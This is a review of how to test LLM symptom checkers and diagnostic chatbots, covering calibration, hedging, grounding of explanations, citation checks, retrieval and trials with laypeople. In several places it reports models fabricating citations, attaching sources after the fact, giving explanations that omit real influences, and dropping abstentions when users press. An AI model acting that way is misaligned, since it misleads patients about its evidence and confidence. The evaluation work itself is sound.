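The confidence ratings did worse in the wider results. The chatbots chose the wrong urgency level 786 times, nearly always one that was too urgent, but gave only about 73 ratings below high, so at least 700 of the wrong answers must have carried high confidence. Clinicians who rated the same vignettes agreed in only 63.1% of pairs, so some doubt was warranted in many cases. The chatbots date from before April 2026, and most now have successors. A "high" rating also has no defined frequency of correct answers, so its calibration can't be tested. Testers should ask for a percentage, although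 percentages were no better a guide to accuracy in the ChatGPT Health test.

Models can also fail in the opposite way, by hedging so much that they tell the patient nothing. *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,387 exam and journal cases into conversations with a simulated patient. The researchers then annotated 943 consultations in which GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat or Gemini 2.5 Flash had failed to give the correct diagnosis. The most common error, found in 40% of these consultations, was hedging or giving generic advice about further tests when the model had already obtained enough evidence.

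The benchmark required a single diagnosis, so an answer such as "could be X or Y" counted against the model, even though it would be a good start to a differential. Annotators who knew the answer may also have judged the evidence sufficient too readily. But some of the hedging was probably avoidable. On 60 difficult cases with the same kind of simulated patient, three resident physicians averaged 48% accuracy and asked fewer questions than five models, which averaged 27%.

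*ClinDEF* seems to show that models were overconfident. It tested 15 models, all since replaced, by having them interview simulated patients and order tests before giving a diagnosis. The models overwhelmingly gave definitive diagnoses despite incomplete evidence, and the best score for acknowledging uncertainty was 4 out of 10.

Both results can be true, even of the same model, and GPT-4o was in both studies. The 40% figure describes only failed consultations, while *ClinDEF* scored successful ones too. The errors also occur at different points, since a model can commit too early or hedge too late, and both are failures to adjust confidence to the evidence. *ClinDEF* also assesses whether a model manages uncertainty responsibly, so a vague hedge would not earn much credit just for acknowledging it. "It could be several things, so see a doctor" has little value for the 52-year-old with chest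 tightness. "Reflux is more likely, but only a hospital test can rule out a heart attack, so go now" is just as uncertain but tells the patient what to do.

A tester can look for both failures by running each case twice, once with the decisive finding and once without it, and checking that the number and the wording both change. The comparison should also cover patients who describe their symptoms less clearly. In *MedRoundsQA*, accuracy was about 7 to 8 points lower for simulated patients with the least education than for those with the most, although the clinical facts were identical. If a system's confidence does not fall by a similar amount, its overconfidence will be greatest with the least educated patients, who are also the least equipped to notice it.

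### How well current models are calibrated

The most relevant recent test of diagnosis gives a better picture of the leading models, with an important exception. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol in October 2026 alongside several "decision models", which choose from fixed options and return a probability for each without writing text. The models were given 172 questions from Spanish medical exams, asked in Spanish and English, and 70 diagnostic vignettes, mostly of rare diseases. Each vignette came with 5 to 18 candidate diagnoses, which included the correct one in 52 cases. The table gives the results for the English exam questions and those 52 vignettes.

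| Model | Exam: confidence / accuracy | Vignettes: confidence / accuracy | Vignette answers stated at 90% or more: right / total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol | 98.8% / 99.4% | 81.4% / 76.9% | 23 / 23 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.4% / 97.7% | 70.3% / 63.5% | 21 / 22 |
| Clef | 91.3% / 93.0% | 62.4% / 59.6% | 5 / 5 |
| Jev | 91.9% / 91.9% | 65.9% / 50.0% | 11 / 13 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 93.4% / 86.0% | 73.0% / 40.4% | 11 / 15 |

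GPT-6 Sol was only slightly overconfident on the vignettes, and all 23 of its most confident answers were right. But with so few answers, the true accuracy at that confidence level could be as low as 86%. Jev's confidence matched its accuracy on the exam but was 16 points too high on the vignettes, so its good calibration on one task did not carry over to another in the same specialty.

The exception is the other 18 vignettes, where every available answer was wrong. The researchers reran all the vignettes with "None of the above" as an extra option. GPT-6 Sol never chose it, and GPT-6 Luna chose it in four of the 18. A patient-facing system has the same problem whenever its own list lacks the correct diagnosis, because if the listed probabilities add up to 100%, none is left for other conditions. The cases were also easier than real use in that the models were given the candidate diagnoses,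 and 60 of the 70 came from published reports that the models may have been trained on.

Each model release needs its own calibration test, because a newer or more accurate model is not necessarily better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 200 general questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that some newer models were less well calibrated than older ones. Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested five models on 500 medical exam questions and found comparatively good calibration only in GPT-5, whose confidence was slightly below its accuracy.

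### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to run the same case several times and use agreement between the answers to measure confidence. Mohamed and colleagues sampled four models six times each and combined the disagreement between answers with two other signals to grade each case's difficulty. All 15 models they tested were less accurate on the cases graded harder. But repetition can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. GPT-6 Sol got 12 of the 52 rheumatology vignettes wrong but changed its answer between runs on only six, so it repeated the same wrong answer in every run on at least six. GPT-6 Luna gave the same answer to every vignette in all three runs and got 19 wrong.

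Recalibration replaces each stated probability with the frequency observed in past cases. If diagnoses stated at 80% have been right 60% of the time, the product shows 60%. In the ten-patient example, this lowers the Brier score from 0.28 to 0.24. It doesn't help distinguish right diagnoses from wrong ones, because all ten still get the same number. Recalibration also depends on having past cases similar to the new ones. A correction based on Jev's exam answers would have changed almost nothing, leaving Jev 16 points overconfident on the vignettes.

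Prediction sets let the length of the list vary with the uncertainty and guarantee how often it includes the correct diagnosis. The method, known as conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Collect patients with confirmed diagnoses whose cases played no part in developing the system.
2. Record the probability the system gave to each patient's correct diagnosis.
3. Choose a cut-off that enough of these probabilities reach. With 99 patients and a 90% target, it is the 90th-highest probability.
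4. Show each new patient every condition at or above the cut-off.

If new patients resemble the earlier ones, at least 90% of the lists will include the correct diagnosis on average. This guarantee covers all patients together, so it can hold even if the system misses every lung clot. With a cut-off of 6%, for example, the invented patient would see reflux, muscle strain, anxiety and heart attack, but not lung clot, which the system rated at 5%. Setting a separate cut-off for each must-not-miss condition solves this problem, but a 99% guarantee for lung clot requires at least 99 confirmed cases of it. No cut-off can add a condition that the system never considered. AMIE's lists lacked the correct diagnosis for 10 of 98 patients, so even showing every item would not have achieved 95%.

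The last remedy is to abstain when confidence is low. With a 90% threshold, GPT-6 Sol would have made no errors on the 52 vignettes but would have withheld an answer on 29. Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested how readily five models decline to answer by replacing the correct option in each exam question with one stating that the information was insufficient. The models varied considerably in how often they chose this option, and some kept giving wrong answers with high confidence. A developer's choice of model can therefore affect how often users get a guess.

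A model that abstains may also give way when the user persists. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) found that conversation reduced reliability, and that the reduction was more severe when the model had to defend an abstention. Testers should therefore have the simulated patient respond to an abstention with "Just tell me what it probably is." They should also check that a system still tells the patient how urgently to seek care when it withholds the list of possible diagnoses.

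## Checking that each diagnosis rests on evidence

A system can state the right probability for reflux and still give the patient a false reason for it. Laypeople who cannot judge the list of diagnoses will probably judge it by the reasons, so a tester has to check those too. A claim is grounded if it is supported by what the patient reported or by a medical source that someone can check. The two kinds of support need separate tests. Suppose a system tells the 52-year-old that the tightness is probably reflux because it gets worse when they lie down. A medical textbook will confirm that reflux does this, but the patient never mentioned lying down. If the system instead writes that pain starting after dinner can't come from the heart, it describes the patient's symptom correctly but makes a false medical claim about it.

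### Auditing the reasons claim by claim

To compare an explanation with the conversation, the tester splits it into single claims about the patient and marks each one as stated, implied, absent or contradicted. The invented patient reported a burning tightness in the chest that started after dinner, and sweating. Here is an equally invented explanation:

> Reflux is the most likely cause. You have a burning feeling in your chest that started this evening after a meal and gets worse when you lie down. You have no breathlessness or sweating, so a heart attack is less likely.

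| Claim about the patient | Mark |
| --- | --- |
| Burning feeling in the chest | Stated |
| Began after a meal | Stated |
| Began this evening | Implied |
| Worse when lying down | Absent |
| No breathlessness | Absent |
| No sweating | Contradicted |

unsupported share = (absent + contradicted) / all claims about the patient = (2 + 1) / 6 = 50%

"No breathlessness" is the easiest of these errors to overlook. The patient mentioned nothing about breathing, and the system treated silence as a denial.

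All three unsupported claims favour reflux over heart attack, which is not visible from the share of claims that are unsupported. Without them, the explanation describes only a burning feeling after a meal, and the patient is also sweating. The tester should therefore delete the unsupported claims and ask a clinician whether what remains justifies the order of the diagnoses.

An explanation that left out the sweating would have no unsupported claims, so the answer key should also name the findings that a fair explanation has to mention. Two people should mark each explanation independently. They will disagree most about what counts as implied, so it helps to report that category separately.

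### Real messages, and the same messages reworded

*Green Shielding* (Li, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) ran an automated version of this audit on 2,697 messages in which patients had asked an online consultation service for a diagnosis. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each proposed reference diagnoses from the facts in the message, and a diagnosis counted if at least two of the three models named it. This gave each message a set of up to ten plausible diagnoses, and the models also marked which of these were highly likely and which were safety-critical.

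The team then tested five older models, most of them small, on the patients' own messages and on versions that another model had rewritten as neutral, third-person case summaries. The table gives the range across the five models, with the doctors' original replies for comparison.

| Measure | Patients' own messages | Reworded messages | Doctors' replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnoses with some support in the message | 96.5–98.2% | 94.6–96.2% | 94.1% |
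| Diagnoses with an unsupported claim about the patient | 24.3–48.1% | 69.8–77.0% | 71.3% |
| Safety-critical diagnoses that the list included | 27.4–44.3% | 24.9–28.5% | 16.7% |
| Average number of diagnoses | 4.5–7.5 | 3.4–3.8 | 2.2 |
| Responses that admitted uncertainty | 59.2–94.6% | 14.3–22.8% | 45.3% |

The top two rows show that nearly every diagnosis had some support in the message, but between a quarter and a half also came with a claim about the patient that the message did not support. A tester who asked only whether each diagnosis was reasonable would have missed those claims.

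The exact rate of unsupported claims is doubtful, though, because an LLM judge, GPT-4.1-mini, flagged them, and the clinicians who checked other parts of the study did not check its flags. The judge flagged 71.3% of the doctors' diagnoses, but the doctors probably did not invent symptoms that often. The answers that admitted the least uncertainty also got the most flags, so the judge may have counted some confident statements as unsupported claims. The coverage figures are also rough, because two clinicians reviewed 50 of the reference sets and agreed that ten lacked at least one safety-critical diagnosis.

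Rewording the messages shortened GPT-5-mini's average list from 7.5 diagnoses to 3.4 and reduced its coverage of safety-critical conditions from 44.3% to 25.3%. But the reworded messages also ended with a request for the single most likely diagnosis, so part of the change is a reasonable response to a narrower question. When Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1-mini to consider safety-critical conditions, it covered more of them, but its average list grew from 3.8 diagnoses to 8.4.

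Their pilot study isolates the effect of wording better. The researchers gave GPT-4.1-mini 949 diagnostic exam questions, then changed one feature at a time. Adding a sentence that conveyed urgency and anxiety changed whether the answer was right on 13.6% of questions, although overall accuracy fell only from 59.9% to 58.7%. Some of those changes would probably have occurred even without the added sentence, because the model's answers vary at random. Adding a user's belief that contradicted the model's usual answer lowered accuracy to 49.2%, which random variation can't explain.

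A diagnosis that rests on evidence should change only when the evidence does. If heart attack is listed for a frightened patient but not for a calm one with the same symptoms, the difference comes from the patient's tone. The claim-by-claim audit can miss this problem because both explanations may contain only true facts. Laypeople encountered it in a University of Oxford study, where two users who sent similar messages got opposite advice.

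Some changes to the list are harmless, since fear can be a clinical clue and two equally plausible conditions may swap places at the bottom. A tester should write each case in several tones, including one version with a wrong guess from the patient, and keep the facts and the final question identical. The tester should run every version several times to measure how much the list varies by chance, then report how often a must-not-miss condition or the urgency advice differs between versions by more than this chance variation.

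### Four checks on a citation

Medical claims need a different audit, and each citation has to pass four checks:

1. The source exists. The link opens, or the title and authors lead to a real publication.
2. It supports this claim. The tester finds the passage and compares the details, including any numbers and the strength of the recommendation.
3. It is current. No newer guideline has replaced it.
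4. It applies to this patient. A leaflet on reflux in babies can be genuine, accurate and up to date, and still be no use to a 52-year-old.

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on AI health misinformation, makes similar distinctions and argues that the usual display of citations often shows only whether a source exists, and sometimes doesn't show even that reliably.

Invented sources were still a problem with GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* collected 2,736 references on orthopaedic recommendations. ChatGPT had fabricated 7.1% of them, and only 49.3% had no errors. The fabrication rate depends heavily on the product. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, every chatbot returned invented citations except OpenEvidence, whose content Apple uses. *Trust, truth and transparency*, a study of surgical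 questions, found no invented citations from Perplexity's research mode, which averaged 38.5 references per response. Unrestricted use of that mode requires a paid subscription.

A cited source may be real but not support the claim. SourceCheckup (2025), an automated audit by Wu and colleagues, used an LLM to judge whether cited web sources supported seven LLMs' answers to medical questions. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises the audit as finding that between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported, and that about 30% of individual statements by GPT-4o with web search were not fully supported. A single unsupported statement is enough for a whole response to count as not fully supported. The models are old, but the method is still sound, and testers should report the percentage of statements that lack full support as well as the percentage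 of responses.

The best recent evidence on a product with web search comes from Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?* In September 2026 they put 3,611 questions to Google and examined the AI Overviews, the summaries above the search results. The questions came from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations with scoring rules written by physicians. Software compared each cited statement with the pages Google had linked to it and found support for 47.1%. Human coders were more lenient on a sample of 100 statements, and correcting for this raises the estimate to 56.7% (95% confidence interval 45% to 69%). Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, and the overview included advice to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

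Overviews lacked citations most often on high-risk questions, where a wrong answer could do the most harm. Of the overviews on these questions, 17.6% had no citations, compared with 6.4% on low-risk questions. This pattern was weaker when the researchers kept only short, single questions, which are closer to normal searches.

### What exact quotations add

A product could make checking easier by showing the relevant sentence from each source. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on this task by having them answer 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes from four clinical guidelines and attach an exact quotation to every clinical claim. An LLM judge that agreed closely with two human annotators decided whether the quotations supported the whole claim. When a claim contained extra details that its quotations didn't support, an LLM searched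 the guideline sections the model had read for the missing evidence. These are five of the 14, most of which now have successors.

| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims the quotations fully support | Claims with full support after the search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
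| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

The larger models almost never made up a quotation. Their most common error was adding a detail that the quotation did not contain. For instance, Claude Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin in pregnancy from 12 weeks, but the passage it quoted recommended the aspirin and gave no starting date. The last column suggests that most such details were in the guideline and the model had quoted too little. Quoting too little is a much milder fault than inventing a detail, but a patient who sees only the quotation can't tell which happened.

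Some rarer faults are more dangerous to patients. A model may turn "should" into "must", or extend advice for people with diabetes to everyone, which fails the fourth check. The test conditions were also favourable, since the researchers wrote the questions from the guidelines and knew the answers were in them. As Zhang and colleagues point out, even a fully supported claim can be wrong if its source is out of date.

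### How retrieval can mislead

Retrieval means a system searches the web or a document collection and gives the results to the model before it answers. This can improve accuracy, particularly with weaker models and newer medicine. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built a retrieval system for dermatology called CORA. It raised GPT-5's accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points on existing exam questions, but by 3.4 points on case reports published after the model's training. Gemma 3, a weaker model, gained 8.6 points on the exam questions and 22.7 on the case reports.

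Those gains cover only the 45.5% of exam questions for which CORA rated its evidence as sufficient after up to three rounds of searching. A product also has to respond to patients when it doesn't find enough evidence, and if it answers them in the same assured format, they won't know that the search failed. Even in CORA's test with physicians, the physicians judged that only 60.6% of the individual sources supported its answer.

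The search may also find the right topic in a poor source. Agnoli and colleagues found that AI Overviews drew more on commercial health publishers and less on academic and government sites than Google's ordinary results did, though the differences in measured quality were small. In *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, GPT-4o answered 60% of neurology questions correctly on its own and 87% when it could search guideline documents. A different model with web search reached 67%. Because the models differed, this is a weak comparison of guidelines with the open web, but it shows why "uses retrieval" is too vague a description for a tester to accept.

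A system can also reach its conclusion first and find a citation afterwards. An earlier version of Gemini did this openly. According to *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, it gave no sources with its answers but had a button that searched the web for similar content and highlighted matching passages. Usually, users can't see which came first. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), also summarised in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, examined the internal workings of a retrieval model and found that whether it attached a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement.

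AI Overviews may work this way too. Their accuracy was unrelated to how well the cited pages supported them, and overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them (40.4% and 39.2% of the available points for accuracy and completeness). Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may write the answer and then look for pages that agree with it. It may also rely mainly on its training, or the pages may be poor, and the study can't separate these explanations.

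A tester with access to the retrieval step can check whether the model relied on a cited page by removing the page and running the case again, then running it once more with a test copy in which the key statement is reversed. If the list of diagnoses and the reasons stay the same in every run, the model did not depend on that page. This isn't always a fault, since a model should resist a page that is plainly wrong, but the citation then misleads the reader about where the claim came from. Testers should also run this test on AegisDx, which checks its reasoning against retrieved evidence.

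### Whether the explanation shows how the model reached its list

A similar doubt applies to the explanation as a whole. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explaining why an answer is correct from explaining why the model produced it. It notes that chatbots' explanations typically offer evidence for the answer and do not necessarily reflect the process inside the model. So when a system writes "I ranked reflux first because the pain began after dinner", the tester should treat that reason as a hypothesis about how the system produced the ranking.

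A tester can easily check the hypothesis by removing dinner from the patient's message and seeing whether reflux becomes less probable. If nothing changes, dinner was probably not the reason. The tester can then add something that should not matter, such as "my sister thinks it's reflux". If the probability of reflux rises and the explanation still mentions only the dinner, the explanation has left out a real influence. One changed case proves little, because a model's output varies between runs and several details may each be enough to produce the same ranking. Over a few hundred cases, the tester can report how often the stated reason made a difference.

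Scores for explanation quality can't replace this test or a test of the diagnosis. On the English cases in the hospital benchmark by Hou and colleagues, GPT-5-mini scored higher than GPT-4o-mini for the stated basis of its final diagnoses (86.7 against 79.8) but much lower for the diagnoses themselves (58.5 against 93.1).

An explanation that fails the test can still be useful. If its claims about the patient are true and its medical reasoning is sound, a reader can judge the argument on its merits, regardless of how the model reached the diagnosis. But the explanation isn't evidence that the system will reason the same way about the next patient.

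### Whether citations help laypeople judge

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a randomised experiment in which 4,927 US adults read AI answers on nine topics, including how often adults need vaccines. Reference links increased trust in the answers as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. The increase was larger among people with less education.

Readers do notice some bad citations. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people trusted answers with randomly chosen citations less than answers with valid ones, but trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. A random citation is often visibly off topic, whereas an invented link can look valid until someone clicks it, which probably explains why the two studies differ. If so, laypeople will miss the bad citations that matter most here, those that link to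 real pages on the right disease but do not support the claim.

Kim and colleagues, who report the most encouraging result, gave 308 people hard factual questions with an AI answer to each. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while clickable sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. The participants were trying to answer correctly, so they had a reason to open the links, but a person with chest tightness at night may be less willing to check them. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people saw gardening, maths and medical answers with indicators of confidence or sources. They rated correct answers only slightly more accurate than incorrect ones (3.77 against 3.62).

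Medical training doesn't remove the problem. Chanda and colleagues had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then showed them CORA's answer and sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician was right and CORA was wrong, those who saw no support in the citations kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a citation supported CORA kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the wrong answers that appeared to have support may have been more plausible. Still, these physicians could evaluate the sources, and the study had asked them to do so.

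None of these experiments showed laypeople a list of possible causes for their own symptoms, so a developer who relies on citations as a safeguard needs to run that test. Participants would see correct and incorrect lists with no citations, citations that support the claims, or citations to real pages that don't support them. The test should measure how much more participants trust correct lists than incorrect ones. If citations raise trust from 60% to 75% for correct lists and from 50% to 65% for incorrect ones, the gap is still ten points, so the citations have increased trust without helping people tell the lists apart.

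## Testing the system with laypeople

A layperson influences the result of a consultation twice, first by choosing what to tell the system and then by deciding what to believe. Suppose the system mentions the right condition in a share m of conversations. A share k of the users who see it mentioned adopt it, and a share g of the other users think of it on their own. Then:

share of users who name the right condition = m × k + (1 − m) × g

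The system's score on complete vignettes is a rough upper limit on m, but m will be lower if people leave out symptoms, and the score gives no information about k. If k were 50%, a system that always mentioned the right condition would still leave half its users with the wrong idea. Testers need real people to measure m and k.

### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered randomised trial from the University of Oxford. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 UK adults each worked through one or two of ten everyday scenarios, written as if the reader were the patient, with conditions ranging from a common cold to a lung clot. Three groups consulted an LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all since replaced). People in a control group used their normal sources at home, mostly search engines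 and the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 responses.

Participants chose a level of care on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, then named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, each wrote a differential diagnosis, and their combined lists formed the answer key for the conditions. A participant needed to name only one condition from the key to be marked correct.

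When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in under 44.2%. The control group named a relevant condition in 47% of cases, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* Its odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the people using the models (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The control group was also more likely to name a dangerous condition.

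The fall from 94.9% to 34.5% slightly exaggerates the problem, because an answer counted as correct if it named any one correct condition, and people tended to write very short lists. The comparison with the control group is fairer, since both groups answered the same question under the same rules.

The LLM groups did not differ significantly from the control group in judging urgency, and all groups tended to underestimate it. With 600 responses per group, the trial could easily have missed a true difference of four or five percentage points. The models' own advice on urgency was wrong in nearly half of cases, so users could not have done very well by copying it.

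### Where the correct answers were lost

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which makes it possible to separate the two losses.

| Model | Full scenario, no user | Mentioned in conversation with a user | Named by the user afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

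The average fell by about 26 points when people supplied the information, and by at least another 34 when they wrote down their own conclusions. Command R+ did worst alone and best in conversation, although the margins of error, about six points, overlap. In the formula, m was about 69%. Even if no user thought of a relevant condition without help, k was at most about 50%.

The researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, to see how the first loss happened. In 16 of them, the user's opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never added any symptoms. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could answer. The models also made mistakes. In two transcripts, the model focused on a minor term in the user's message ("Saudi Arabia" in one case), and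 in two others it gave a correct answer but added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail.

In the most alarming example, which involved a bleed around the brain, two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a classic sign of such a bleed, so the difference in advice had some clinical basis. But a severe headache with a stiff neck needs urgent assessment either way, and a doctor would have asked how it began.

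The second loss happened after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, and users then listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have given about 34%, so users could barely tell good suggestions from bad ones. Some may have written one condition and moved on because they were being paid £2.25 and had no real illness, but the control group had the same incentives and did better.

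Thirty transcripts are too few to estimate how common each mistake is. Some users steered the conversation back after a model's error, and one seems to have held back a symptom to test the model's suggestions. A tester should look for such successes too, because they may show which wording helps.

### Exam questions and simulated patients as substitutes

A trial with people is slow and expensive, so the researchers checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted its results.

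The first was a set of 236 medical exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios. The models' scores on these questions were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

The second test replaced each participant with GPT-4o, which played a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations and chose the right level of care in 57.3%. Both figures overestimate how well the real participants did. The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care in either all ten conversations or none, so the ten conversations were apparently more like repeated answers from one person than answers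 from ten people.

The simulation also did not predict which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients did ten points better on one scenario than another, real users did only two to three points better at choosing care and no better at naming conditions. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, so a moderate relationship remains possible. A newer model might also play patients more realistically. Until someone shows that it does, simulated patients are useful for finding faults in a system but not for estimating how well its users will do.

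### SymptomAI and people with real symptoms

The Oxford participants read about symptoms they did not have. The SymptomAI study by Breda and colleagues recruited Fitbit users who had symptoms of their own. It enrolled 40,000 people, of whom 13,917 completed at least one conversation with a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, since replaced. The researchers randomly assigned them to five interview styles:

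1. The user led the conversation, as in an ordinary chat.
2. The chatbot asked a fixed set of standard medical questions.
3. It covered the same topics but could skip or reword questions.
4. It chose its own questions and updated its list of diagnoses at every turn.
5. It chose its own questions and gave a list only at the end.

Afterwards, 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider, and three family physicians evaluated 517 of these cases. For each conversation, two physicians each wrote a list of five diagnoses from a transcript with the chatbot's own lists removed. The third compared all three lists without knowing who had written them. SymptomAI's lists were more accurate than the physicians', with an odds ratio of 2.56. This means that when only one of two compared lists contained the reported diagnosis, it was SymptomAI's about 72% of the time.

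The physicians were at a disadvantage because they could not ask questions or look anything up. When they were confident in their own lists, they did about as well as SymptomAI, and its lead came from the conversations that left them unsure. The study therefore shows that the model was better at listing possible diagnoses from a transcript with limited information, but not that it would outperform a doctor who conducted the interview.

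The comparison of interview styles is more useful to a developer. Accuracy was 27.6% higher on average when the chatbot led the interview than when the user did. The top five included the reported diagnosis in 77.5% of conversations when the chatbot asked standard medical questions and 72.1% when it chose its own, a difference that could be due to chance. Randomisation makes the first difference good evidence that asking questions improves the list, provided that the people who finished the interview and reported a diagnosis were similar across groups.

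The study's main weakness is that participants reported their own diagnoses. Fewer than 9% of the people who completed a conversation reported a diagnosis, and those who recovered without seeing a doctor had none to report. Self-reports also depend on memory, and some participants already knew their diagnosis when they described their symptoms. All the participants had seen the chatbot's list before they reported a diagnosis, and seeing it could have influenced what they told their doctor or remembered afterwards.

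The researchers also excluded conversations in which the user typed fewer than ten words or which a Gemini-based filter classified as impossible to assess. These exclusions are reasonable for a comparison with physicians, but they remove some of the worst communication failures, which the Oxford trial counted.

### Why the two results are compatible

SymptomAI's evaluators scored the list on the screen, while the Oxford researchers scored what people wrote down after reading the model's answers. In the formula, SymptomAI's top-5 accuracy, which an automated rater put at 77.7%, is an estimate of m, and the Oxford figure of under 34.5% is an estimate of the whole expression. For comparison with SymptomAI's 77.7%, the Oxford models mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7 to 73.2% of conversations. This comparison is rough because the scoring rules and patients were different, but the two studies'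 results are much closer at this stage than their headline figures are.

Breda and colleagues attribute the Oxford result largely to laypeople giving incomplete or wrong information. Those omissions and errors explain the first loss, but the second loss was larger. Even if a perfect interview had raised m to 94.9%, with k still at 50% about 47% of users would have named a relevant condition, no better than the control group. The SymptomAI study surveyed participants' satisfaction but did not measure what they concluded from the list, so it offers no evidence that k was any higher.

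### What happens after the first message

People also leave out important facts when they use chatbots outside experiments. Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, examined 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots and found that some users left out context or asked leading questions, which can prompt a model to agree with the user.

Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* that most tests start after someone has turned a vague complaint into a clear medical problem. They call the missing stage the preformulation gap. In July 2026 they tested three models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on four cases with openings such as "leg sore maybe pulled it". Later messages revealed the danger, which in the sore leg case was a swollen calf after a long journey, suggesting a clot.

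In 9 of 12 conversations, the first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions, though it often asked questions in the same message. Such advice can be safe, but a patient who reads a few lines about muscle strain may close the chat before reaching a question about swelling. When the researchers instructed the models to ask the most important questions first, none of the 12 first replies gave self-care advice.

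The instruction did less to improve the models' questions. In a second test, a simulated patient with vomiting revealed facts only when asked. The patient's diabetes, which made the vomiting dangerous, came up early in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of three with it. Every model recognised the emergency once the patient mentioned a skipped insulin dose, so the weakness was in the models' questions rather than their medical knowledge.

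The models handled the chest pain case better. After the message "chest hurt", all three immediately gave emergency warnings and asked questions, even without the instruction. The invented 52-year-old might therefore get a safer response by typing "chest tightness" than "bad heartburn after dinner", so a tester should run both.

This was a small demonstration with one run per condition, no harmless cases for comparison and no blinded scoring, so it can't show how often current products make these errors. It still gives testers a simple check of whether the system asks for the decisive fact before it offers reassurance.

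### Repeats with newer models

No published trial appears to have repeated the Oxford design with the models people use in late 2026. Much of the newer research still tests models without users. For example, Kopka and Feufel (2026) studied prompts that make a model's output reflect human reasoning but left the effect on users' decisions to future studies.

The closest published result supports the Oxford finding on urgency. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which laypeople judged urgency before and after using a tool. Accuracy did not improve with an LLM (54.8% before, 54.2% after), but it rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with a high-performing symptom checker. The symptom checker may have helped more because it asks all the questions and ends with one clear recommendation, though the trial did not isolate that effect.

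Medical training may also help people use an LLM. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students, whose top diagnosis was correct in 77.5% of cases with an LLM and 32.4% without one. Medical students know which findings matter and can recognise a plausible answer, so testers should not use them as stand-ins for patients.

Huazhong University of Science and Technology ran a much larger trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. According to its registry entry, 6,360 people each read one of 48 vignettes, then gave up to three diagnoses and a level of care both before and after using either DeepSeek or a search engine. The trial was completed in July 2025, so its DeepSeek models, V3 and R1, are also old. The entry contains no results.

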